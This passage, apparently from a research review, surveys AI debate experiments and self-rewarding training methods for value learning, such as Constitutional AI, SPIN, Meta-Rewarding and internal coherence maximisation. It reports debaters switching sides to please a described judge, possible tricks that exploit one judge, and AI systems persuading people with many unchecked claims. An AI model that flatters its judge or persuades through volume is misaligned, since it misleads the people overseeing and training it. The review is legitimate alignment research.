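2. The program continued the debate from both speeches to the end.
3. It scored each speech by the judge's average final confidence in that side.
4. A variant of DPO, the method that trains directly on comparisons, made the better speech more probable.

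After two rounds of training, the model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points, even though the reward never used the answer key. The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than before. Consultants trained in the same way quoted less and repeated themselves, and training them did not make the judge more accurate.

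The debaters may also have learned tricks that worked only on this judge. To test this, Arnesen and colleagues showed the same debates to GPT-4o, which they had not fine-tuned. The two judges' rankings of the debaters matched almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was 0.51. Having an opponent seems to make such tricks less effective, perhaps because an unsupported claim looks worse next to a well-supported one.

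Most of the improvement apparently came from seeing evidence for both answers side by side, and very little from refutation, which fits poorly with the theory. Arnesen and colleagues also gave the judge two one-sided cases, one for each answer, written by consultants who never saw each other's arguments. The judge was right 75% of the time with these cases, compared with 77% for debate and 68% for a single consultant. It was also as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates. Either the debaters were poor at refuting each other or the judge ignored their refutations.

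These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, which are far weaker than current ones. Stronger debaters may be better at refuting arguments, but they may also be better at building the obfuscated arguments described earlier. Arnesen and colleagues note that their results don't rule out this risk.

### What an answer key leaves out

All of these accuracy figures depend on a list of correct answers. Even the self-play experiment, whose reward did not use the list, needed it to set up each debate between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous, which would have excluded the question about the dying friend.

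So these experiments measure how well a judge can extract what a debater already knows. For value learning, debate would also have to improve the judge's verdicts on questions where neither debater knows the answer, and an experiment with an answer key can't show that it does.

In the nine-task comparison, debate helped when the judge was missing information and did little when everyone had the same material. Debaters could give the dying friend's relative facts that she lacks, but once she knows them, she is closer to the judge in the six tasks where debate hardly helped. The analogy is loose, because those tasks had right answers that a stronger judge could have found. Still, the results give little reason to assume that debate would help her with the value judgement that remains.

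Researchers could instead compare models' verdicts with people's. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) collects 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum. It assumes that such dilemmas rarely have a single correct answer, so it compares the spread of models' verdicts with the spread of people's. If 70 out of 100 people would blame someone, a model that blames him in 70% of its answers matches them better than a model that always blames him. This comparison provides an outside reference, but it is less useful for testing debate, because a debate that improved people's judgement would move their verdicts away from where they started and lower the score.

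### Debaters who guess what the judge wants

In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested testing debate on moral questions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) did so with 145 questions that have no answer key. One asks whether a scientist should continue a project after realising that the military will probably use it for mass destruction.

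The researchers first tried to establish what each of four models believed. They asked every question repeatedly and in different wordings, and dropped it if any model's answer changed. They treated the stable answer as the model's belief, which they admit is a rough measure. Then they described to a model a judge who would probably favour the side it had rejected, and asked which side it wanted to defend. In one case, a model had put duty ahead of retribution, so they described a vindictive judge who liked vigilante justice.

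Models frequently switched to the side that the described judge would prefer, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. The described judge was fictional. The actual judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective and given no personality.

The original proposal let debaters choose their side to encourage honesty, since nobody would have to defend something false. That works if the opponent can expose a false answer. On a moral question, agreeing with the judge from the start may be the best way to win. If so, training would reinforce it, and the judge would hear her own opinion from a more eloquent speaker. The models in this experiment had no training in debate, so it doesn't show how far self-play would strengthen this tendency to agree.

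All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own earlier answer. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have shared the debaters' views, since developers train these models on similar text and in similar ways. A model arguing for its own belief would then usually be arguing for the judge's belief too.

The judge chose the same side of a question in about 85% of repeated debates, regardless of who argued for it, and Carro and colleagues suspect that its prior beliefs strongly influenced its choices. In consultancy the figure was 78%. Some of this consistency is unsurprising because some of the questions are easy, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications that he doesn't have. Asking the judge for its opinion before each debate would separate these explanations, and Carro and colleagues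 recommend measuring judges' beliefs in future work.

Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without being told which ones matched the speaker's belief. It judged that the arguments against the speaker's belief were clearer and more relevant and cited more evidence. So a developer would reward different speeches depending on whether the judge scored argument quality or picked a side.

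Speaking order also affected who won. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won more often than chance would explain in all but one pairing of models. Researchers can remove this advantage by having both debaters write their speeches at the same time.

### Everyday dilemmas, and who speaks first

Order had much larger effects when models had to agree among themselves. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. They chose posts on which human commenters disagreed most. The models could blame the post's author, the other people, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. They debated in pairs for up to four rounds and stopped when they agreed. Their instructions were to find the correct verdict and not to change their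 minds just to agree.

In one version, both models answered at the same time and read each other's reasons before the next round. They agreed immediately on 53% to 66% of the dilemmas. The next table shows the share of all dilemmas on which each model changed its first verdict.

| Pair | Changes by the first model | Changes by the second model | Never agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 28.2% | 9.4% |
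| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.6% | 41.2% | 17.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.1% | 33.3% | 11.5% |

GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini. The two models initially disagreed but later agreed on about 290 dilemmas, so in at least 284 of these they settled on GPT-4.1's first verdict. A developer who collected these agreed verdicts would therefore mostly get GPT-4.1's initial opinions rather than the results of careful deliberation. GPT-4.1's verdicts were also much more lenient, clearing the dilemma's author of blame in about 80% of cases, compared with a little over half for the other two models.

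In the other version, the models spoke in turn, and GPT-4.1's behaviour reversed. When Claude spoke first, nearly 90% of their debates ended in agreement within the first round. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, only 40% did, well below the 66% they reached without seeing each other's answers.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate these effects. For GPT-4.1, a verdict given by another model earlier in the same round multiplied the odds of choosing that verdict by 9.2. If two verdicts were otherwise equally likely, one earlier speaker would raise the probability of that speaker's verdict from 50% to about 90%. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, which is almost no effect.

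The main difference between the two versions was whether GPT-4.1 had already given its own verdict when it read another model's verdict and reasons. It almost never changed a verdict it had given, but it readily adopted one it read first. Arguments alone can't easily explain this, since it read the other model's reasons in both versions.

The models' reasoning looks more thoughtful in the transcripts. Another model labelled the values in each explanation, such as empathy or personal autonomy. In debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, the overlap between the two debaters' values grew by 30% to 60%. After changing their verdicts, Claude and Gemini often used the language of personal boundaries and autonomy that GPT-4.1 had used. The labels don't show whether those values persuaded them or whether they changed sides first and then adopted the reasons for the new verdict.

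When asked to value agreement as much as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often but did not agree more often. The models are older and lack extended reasoning, so newer ones may respond differently to the same set-up. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran each debate only once. The lesson for value learning is to vary the speaking order and check whether the verdict changes.

### Why discussion among copies can leave beliefs where they were

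Copies of one model start with the same opinions, unlike different models, and their answers differ only because each is sampled at random. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested how much such copies gain from discussion. Five copies answered a question, then read one another's answers and answered again for several rounds, and a majority vote decided the final answer. The researchers compared this with a vote on the first answers, without discussion.

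Across seven sets of questions, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, averaged 72.1% accuracy. The best form of discussion raised this to 73.8%, while voting without discussion reached 76.9%. Discussion beat voting on some sets, such as medical questions, where its best result was 81.6% against 79.4%. One set used human preference labels, which makes it the closest of the seven to value learning, and accuracy on it stayed between 47% and 51% with every method.

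Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a mathematical model. Each copy has a weight for every possible answer and chooses an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, a copy adds 1 to an answer's weight for every copy that gave that answer. Under these rules, a copy's belief in the right answer is a *martingale*, which means its expected value after the next round equals its current value.

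Suppose there are two answers, and each of the five copies starts with a weight of 3 on the right one and 2 on the wrong one. Each copy then has a 60% chance of answering correctly. After the first round, the weights add up to 10 and

new belief = (3 + number of right answers) / 10

The belief rises to 0.8 if all five copies happen to be right and falls to 0.4 if only one is. On average three of the five are right, so the expected belief is (3 + 3) / 10 = 0.6, the same as at the start. Each later round also leaves the expected belief unchanged.

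A vote on the first answers does better, because at least three of the five are right about 68% of the time. But voting strengthens whatever leaning the copies share, so it only helps if they lean toward the right answer to begin with. If they start with 2 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, discussion leaves the expected belief at 0.4, and the vote is right only 32% of the time.

The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is right, so it also applies to questions with no right answer. If five copies of the model discuss the dying friend, their leaning should stay the same on average over many discussions. Any single discussion may still move them towards telling him or towards silence, purely because of the random order of the first few answers. Training the model on that outcome would make a chance shift part of its values.

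The main assumption is that a copy counts answers and ignores the arguments attached to them. If good arguments were more convincing than bad ones, beliefs would move towards the truth and the martingale result would fail. In the experiments, the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. Choi and colleagues improved accuracy a lot by stopping a copy from changing its answer once it was right. On formal logic, this raised accuracy after five rounds from 50% to 68%, but the method requires knowing the right answer.

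The result concerns copies of a model that discuss a question while answering it, with no winner, no separate judge and no training on the exchange. It therefore doesn't refute the debate game, in which training under a zero-sum reward is supposed to make the debaters better at exposing mistakes. But it does mean that discussion among copies is no substitute for that training or for the judge.

### Can a human judge resist the debaters?

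A human judge has information that the copies lack, but skilled debaters may be able to sway her verdict. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first posted in June, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive AI systems have become. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

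The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for cash prizes. They shifted people's views 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems shifted them another 4.6 points. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7p, and talking to an AI system raised it by about 21p.

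The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted them to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants' suspicion that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate.

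If judges of moral arguments react in the same way, a debater can win by saying more and will learn to do so in training. But participants in this study heard only one side and were not asked to judge, which makes their situation more like consultancy than debate. In a debate, a rival AI system would be just as fast and could point out false claims. In the story experiment, persuasiveness made judges less accurate without an opponent and more accurate with one. Those judges could rely on verified quotations, though, and in the later self-play experiment refutation hardly affected the verdict.

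Strict length limits would stop a debater from winning through quantity, but they wouldn't make the judge hard to persuade. Even at human length and speed, the AI systems matched the debaters who had practised against AI, and those debaters moved people 9.7 points further than a neutral chat did. When two equally fluent debaters have the same number of words, the evidence could decide a factual debate. But if they disagree over how to weigh a goodbye against a few calm weeks, the judge's existing leanings or the more moving description may decide the winner.

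One way to tell reflection from momentary influence is to check how long a change of mind lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the effect of talking to AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Some people may have realized that the arguments were weak, and others may have just forgotten good ones. Developers who trained on verdicts collected straight after a debate would be treating the full 12.9 points as information about what people value. Asking the same judges again some weeks later would show how many verdicts had lasted, but developers would still have to decide which answer to train on when the two differed.

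## How models are trained on their own judgements

Asking every judge twice would double the cost of collecting verdicts, which was already expensive. Much of the research since 2022 has tried to cut that cost by having a model produce the verdicts. All of the resulting algorithms start with some human input, but they differ in what that input is, how much of the judging it determines, and whether the judge changes during training.

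### Written principles in place of labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot at the AI company Anthropic to avoid harmful answers without using human labels for harm. They started with a model that human feedback had made helpful, including with requests it should have refused. They also wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. In the first stage, the model corrected its own answers:

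1. The model answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful response, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. It receives one of the principles, drawn at random, and criticises its answer.
3. It rewrites the answer in light of the criticism.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions.

In the wifi example, the model first recommends an app for hacking the network. It then criticizes this answer as an invasion of privacy and revises it to advise against hacking. The team then took a *pretrained* model, which had only learned to continue text, and trained it to imitate the revisions.

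In the second stage, this new model wrote two responses to each prompt. A separate feedback model was given both, along with a principle such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Its probabilities served as the training labels, so if it gave response A a 70% probability of being better, the reward model learned to predict that A wins 70% of the time. The team trained the reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then continued as in RLHF.

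Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than a model trained on human labels for both qualities. Part of this lead may have arisen because the crowdworkers were told to prefer a refusal with an explanation over an evasive one, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasiveness. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI labels are better than human labels collected under the same instructions.

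The model's critiques of its own responses were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful. Large models did about as well when they skipped the critique. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing between responses, it gave its choice a probability close to 100%, and the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues fixed this by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. They chose that range because the resulting models behaved better, so the range reflects a further human judgement that isn't in any of the principles.

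Sixteen short principles leave out a lot, and the feedback model has to fill the gaps with what it learned in pretraining. A wise, ethical, polite and friendly person might tell the dying friend that his treatment has failed, or might keep quiet, so the model's judgement depends on what it has learned about wisdom and kindness. But this standard stays fixed while the policy trains, because the feedback model and the reward model don't change.

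### Telling the examples from the model's own text

*SPIN*, short for self-play fine-tuning, has no judge at all. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a set of prompts and a good example answer to each. In every round, the model from the previous round writes its own answer y′ to each prompt. The new model then learns to separate the example y from y′ by minimising

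log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = λ · [log(π(y) / π_old(y)) − log(π(y′) / π_old(y′))]

Here π is the new model, π_old is the previous model, and λ controls how far the model can move in one round. The margin m grows when the new model makes the example more probable and the previous model's answer less probable. The formula has the same form as DPO's when the example is always the preferred answer. The new model then becomes the opponent for the next round.

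If training solves each round exactly, the update is

π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) · (p_data(y) / π_old(y))^(1/λ)

where p_data is the distribution that the examples come from. Suppose 80% of the example answers would tell the dying friend the truth, while the model tells him only half the time. With λ = 2, the model's share rises to 67% after one round and 74% after two, and it approaches 80%. At 80%, the model's answers are indistinguishable from the examples and training has nothing left to correct. Chen and colleagues prove that this match is the only point where the process stops, provided the model is able to represent the examples' distribution.

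SPIN raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, although the model had already trained on the same examples. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and the gains then approached zero. Comparing its own text with the examples improved the model more than further passes of ordinary imitation on the same data, which added less than a point.

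Chen and colleagues describe the examples as human data, but the set they used consists of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models, so the standard in this experiment was a chatbot that had itself learned from people. Whether the examples come from people or from a chatbot, SPIN cannot go beyond them, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so if 80% is the wrong share of families to advise to speak, SPIN will reproduce that error.

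### Grading its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, removed the need for an example answer to every prompt. They started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and 3,200 human-written answers that taught it to follow instructions. Another 1,630 examples taught it to grade answers out of five. The model wrote these grades itself, but the team kept only those that ranked the answers in the same order as people had. The loop then ran as follows:

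1. A fixed chatbot writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades every answer three times, and the program averages the grades. A written rubric adds points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. DPO makes the highest-scoring answer more probable and the lowest-scoring one less probable.
5. The updated model writes and grades the answers in the next round.

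The next table gives the results. The win rate is the share of 805 test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Measure | Model 1 (human data only) | Model 2 | Model 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answer length relative to model 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The agreement figures matter more for value learning, because they suggest that the judge improved without new human rankings. But the examples of grading had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added only three points. The wording of the rubric had a larger effect than either. With a different five-point scale, the model agreed with people on just 26.6% of pairs before it learned to grade, presumably because it gave many answers the same score.

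Some of the rise in the win rate may be due to longer answers, which model judges tend to favour. As a check, Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and also preferred the later models. During training, the team also used an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to compare saved versions and decide when to stop.

Each round of Yuan and colleagues' method changes the judge as well as the answers, whereas Constitutional AI keeps the reward model fixed. They ran only three rounds in one setting and did no safety evaluation. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the performance of a similar self-judging method fell in the third round.

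### Judging the judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to keep the judge improving by giving the model a third role, that of meta-judge. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each answer eleven times, giving its reasoning and a score each time. The average scores determine which answers to train on, as before. To train the judge, the program picks the answer whose scores varied most. As meta-judge, the model compares the judgements of that answer two at a time and decides which one applies the rubric more accurately. An Elo calculation turns these comparisons into a ranking, and DPO trains the model towards the best judgement and away from the worst.

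The researchers started from a version of Llama 3 8B that already followed instructions, so its win rate before the loop was 22.9%. This win rate uses the same test prompts but adjusts for answer length. After four rounds it reached 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for a version without the meta-judge. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

The researchers added no new human labels during these rounds, but they did adjust for possible biases in the model's judgements. The judge favoured long answers, so when several answers had similar scores, the program chose the shortest as the winner. The meta-judge favoured long judgements, so the program discarded pairs in which the preferred judgement was too long. The program also ran each comparison in both orders and adjusted the weights, in case the model favoured whichever judgement came first. These corrections relied on the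 researchers' knowledge that length and order should not count, which the model's own judgements would have contradicted.

Moral bias is harder to correct this way. An answer's length is easy to measure, but there is no simple measure of a lean towards sparing the dying friend, and people disagree about whether it is a bias at all. A meta-judge can catch a judgement that misreads the rubric, but it may miss a misunderstanding of kindness that affects all three roles.

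### Preferences that go in circles

Scoring answers on one scale assumes that they have a consistent order from worst to best. Collective preferences may not have one. Suppose three relatives rank the options of telling the dying friend, asking how much he wants to know, and saying nothing:

| Relative | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | Tell | Ask | Say nothing |
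| Ben | Ask | Say nothing | Tell |
| Clara | Say nothing | Tell | Ask |

Two of the three prefer telling to asking, two prefer asking to silence, and two prefer silence to telling. A Bradley-Terry reward model cannot represent this cycle, because it would have to reward telling more than asking, asking more than silence, and silence more than telling. The closest fit gives all three options the same reward.

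*Nash learning* works directly with a preference function, P(y beats y′), which gives the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another. Two copies of the policy each propose an answer, and each copy's payoff is its probability of winning. The aim is a Nash equilibrium. If one copy always says "tell", the other can win two times out of three by saying nothing. The equilibrium is for both to choose each option a third of the time, because neither can then gain by changing its strategy.

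*Self-play preference optimisation* moves towards such an equilibrium in rounds. The basic update is

π_new(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(η · W(y))

where W(y) is the average probability that y beats an answer from the current policy, and η sets the step size. Suppose the policy tells the friend 60% of the time, asks 20% of the time and stays silent 20% of the time. Telling then has a W of 0.50, asking 0.43 and silence 0.57. The update makes silence more common, because silence beats the policy's most frequent answer.

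Nothing in this process checks whether P is correct. Two copies of the same policy each win half the time on average whether their answers are good or bad, so only P can distinguish one answer from another. If Ben and Clara both came to rank telling first, the equilibrium would change from an even mixture to telling every time. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) used PairRM, a ready-made model that compares two responses, as its preference function. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that the version of this method trained from the same Llama model as the self-judging loop used a reward model trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 data. That version's length-adjusted win rate was 38.8%, close to the loop's 39.4%.

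The equilibrium is a fair summary of the relatives' votes, but it may be poor advice, because a family that asks what to do would get an answer that depends on a random draw. The mathematics provides a way to act on conflicting preferences once someone has made the value judgement that every pairwise preference should count equally.

### Votes and confidence as rewards

Some methods do without preferences, grades and example answers. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training with less human input, describe one that rewards agreement. The model answers the same question several times, and the most common answer stands in for the answer key. Each response earns 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't. A common training algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

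advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model gives ten answers about the dying friend, seven for telling him and three for silence. The average reward is 0.7, so each answer for telling has an advantage of 0.65 and each answer for silence has one of −1.53. Training then makes the model more likely to favour telling him, although it adds no information about the friend or anyone's wishes.

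A vote needs answers that the program can match, which is easy for numbers and hard for paragraphs of advice. One variant groups answers by meaning before counting them. Other methods reward confidence instead, which requires no matching. Intuitor, one such method, looks at the model's probabilities for the next *token*, a word or part of a word, and measures how far they are from an even spread over the whole vocabulary. The reward is the average of

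KL(even spread ‖ next-token probabilities)

over all tokens in the response. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 50% and 50% give a reward of 0. Probabilities of 90% and 10% give about 0.51, and 99% and 1% give about 1.61. The formula contains no term for whether the confident choice is right.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) defines the reward even more simply, as the log-probability that the current model assigns to a response. With this reward, β = 1 and the current model as the reference, maximising the KL-penalised objective from the first section squares each response's probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If the model gives telling the friend a probability of 60% and the alternative 40%, one round of training changes these to 69% and 31%.

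Such rewards have nevertheless improved performance in mathematics and code. According to Yang and colleagues, training a model to be more certain of its answers works only if the model already gives good solutions a useful share of the probability and tends to be more confident when it is correct. Researchers can test both conditions on mathematics problems with known answers, but on questions of value they would need human verdicts instead.

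### Labels that predict one another

*Internal coherence maximisation* (ICM) asks more of a model than confidence in single answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searched for a whole set of labels that fit together. Their method gives each set the score

U = α · (sum of log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

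where α balances the two parts. The log-probabilities come from a pretrained model that reads the other labelled examples first. A contradiction occurs when, for instance, the labels say both that A is better than B and that B is better than A.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. The consistency rule allows only one claim from each pair to be true. For a model that has learned the ordinary concept of harmlessness, "honesty is more harmless" and "correct code is more harmless" each make the other more likely. Choosing lying and cheating as more harmless would also be consistent, but the pretrained model gives that combination a lower probability because of what it learned from text.

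Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, or one it has already labelled, and assigns the label the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. It repairs any contradictions, choosing whichever repair scores best.
4. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on.

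Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. In a test on common misconceptions, the final accuracy fell only moderately even when all the initial labels were wrong.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 models after training on labels from different sources.

| Task | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (answer key) |
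| Is this claim true? | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (human labels) |

The question about helpful and harmless replies is the closest to value learning. Training on the model's own labels worked slightly better here than training on human labels. But the test counted a reply as better if it won a majority vote among four people, while the human training labels came from one person per pair and were probably noisier. ICM therefore predicted the majority view slightly better than training on individual opinions did, but this doesn't show that the model's judgements were better than the majority's.

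This task needed the consistency rule, because without it the search almost always ended by giving every pair the same label. In another test, ICM's labels produced better models every time than randomly corrupted labels of equal accuracy. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels follow the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the remaining mistakes also follow that understanding, and checking the labels for consistency would be a poor way to find them.

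Wen and colleagues also tried the method at a larger scale. They gave 5,000 pairs of responses to the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, along with the statement "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". They used ICM to label the pairs, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that reward model to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. On average, this assistant matched one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

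This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can supply a usable standard without new human labels. It covers every step from labels to a trained assistant and compares the result with good human data. But the grader was another Anthropic reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so the result shows agreement with that model's standard. In a direct test of the reward models, those trained on human labels did better on average when both kinds had 5,000 pairs.

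Wen and colleagues showed a limit of ICM with a deliberately impossible task. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and labelled a poem as better whenever it contained the word "sun". The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. It could draw on a widely shared idea of a good poem from the pretraining text, but not on this person's taste. ICM would have the same problem with the dying friend's wishes. It might recover what people commonly write about honesty with dying people, but it has no way to learn what he told his sister last year.

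### Verifiers and rubrics that train with the model

Later work increasingly trains the evaluator too. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers, of which 318 are mainly about evaluators, and 82% of those 318 appeared in 2026. The survey ranks training signals by strength, from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided assessment of itself, and demonstrated improvement follows roughly the same order. This suggests that models may improve less when learning values, because nothing like a proof checker exists for them.

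Yang and colleagues describe how to train self-taught evaluators without human preference labels. The model writes a good answer to a human-written instruction and a deliberately worse one, which fixes the intended verdict in advance. The model then reasons about the pair, and training keeps only the reasoning that reaches that verdict. This works if someone can reliably make an answer worse, for example by leaving out a requested item. In the case of the dying friend, making a worse answer would require already knowing whether removing a hard truth makes it worse, which is the original question.

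Other evaluators rely on more than the model's own judgement. RL Tango trains a model together with a verifier that checks its reasoning, and the rewards for both depend on the final outcome. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can accept or reject the result regardless of how the model rates it.

Some methods also let the rubric change during training. Two from 2026 are EvoRubrics, which trains a policy and a rubric-writing model together, and AMARIS, which revises its rubrics using a record of the policy's earlier outputs. A changing rubric can be updated to cover problems that its first version missed. But someone would have to reread it and decide whether each change is an improvement, whereas a person can read Constitutional AI's 16 principles before training and know they won't change. Chen, Wang and Qu found few systems that rewrite their own evaluators without human review, and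 nearly all the work they surveyed still leaves people to audit the results.

### Which human input remains

Yang and colleagues write that the criteria used by evaluators built on human judgement "still trace back" to preferences, annotations, rubrics or expert standards that people supplied. The next table compares the methods on this point.

| Method | What determines the reward | Outside reference |
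| --- | --- | --- |
| Constitutional AI | A fixed reward model | 16 principles and human comparisons about helpfulness |
| SPIN | Difference from example answers | The example answers |
| Self-Rewarding | The current model's grades | A rubric, human-written answers and human rankings |
| Meta-Rewarding | Grades from a judge trained on its own comparisons | A rubric, human rankings and corrections for length and order |
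| Self-play preference optimisation | A fixed preference function | The human and AI comparisons behind that function |
| Majority vote | The most common sampled answer | The questions and the pretraining text |
| Confidence | The model's own probabilities | The questions and the pretraining text |
| Internal coherence maximisation | A reward model trained on ICM's labels | A task description, a consistency rule and the pretraining text |
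| Self-taught evaluators | A judge trained on pairs with a known winner | Human-written instructions and the pretraining text |

The claim holds for Constitutional AI, Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding, where people wrote the principles or rubric and also supplied comparisons. It also holds for self-play preference optimisation if the preference function came from people, although GPT-4 may supply some of the comparisons. SPIN depends similarly on its examples. Yang and colleagues don't extend the claim to rewards based on majority votes or confidence, because the immediate evidence for those rewards comes from the model.

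ICM is a harder case. Its task description uses the words "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" without defining them, and the model fills in their meaning from text written mostly by people. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes this kind of optimisation as unsupervised on its own but semi-supervised if pretraining is included. On that reading, even a majority vote traces back to people, because the model's leanings came from human text.

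Even when a standard came from people, they may not still be able to correct it. In these experiments, the human information that shaped the reward was in place before the loop began. If public opinion about telling patients the truth changed halfway through training, the change would not affect any of these loops until developers added new data.

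## What a training loop converges to when its standard is its own

If nothing new enters a training loop, its starting model and update rule determine where it ends. For the simplest loop in which a model judges its own outputs, a few lines of algebra give the end point.

### How the favourite answer takes over

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, studied training in which a model's own probabilities serve as the reward. They call the effect *sharpening*, a shift towards the answers that the model already rates highest. In the simplest version, the reward for an answer y is log π_t(y), where π_t is the policy at the start of round t. The next policy π maximises

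average of log π_t(y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_t)

This is the KL-penalised objective from the first section, with λ in place of β and the current model in place of a fixed reference. Putting the new reward into the general solution from that section gives

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(log π_t(y) / λ) = π_t(y)^(1 + 1/λ)

Each round therefore raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results. With λ = 1, this is the squaring described in the previous section. The power is always greater than one, so the leading answer gains on all the others. The table shows this with λ = 1 for a model that starts out fairly undecided about the dying friend.

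| | Tell him | Ask how much he wants to know | Say nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After one round | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| After two rounds | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| After three rounds | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0.001 |

The calculation doesn't depend on what people think. Even if the friend and all his relatives would rather someone asked him, the numbers stay the same and telling still wins.

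A stronger penalty only delays this. With λ = 10 the power is 1.1, and the model needs about 22 rounds to get as far as it got in three with λ = 1. Even a small lead is enough. If the model starts with three answers at 34%, 33% and 33%, then with λ = 1 the first answer reaches 99.9% after eight rounds. The model keeps more than one answer only if they start exactly tied for first place.

Because a language model's answers are whole texts, the loop can converge to advice that only a minority of the model's answers gave. Suppose a model advises telling the friend in 60% of its answers but words that advice in thousands of ways, while most of the other 40% use the same stock sentence in favour of silence. That sentence is the most probable single text, so the loop converges to it.

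### Majority votes end in the same place

Counting answers instead of texts avoids this reversal. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed the majority-vote reward described in the previous section. If the most common answer has probability p, the ideal update is

new p = p · e^(1/λ) / (p · e^(1/λ) + 1 − p)

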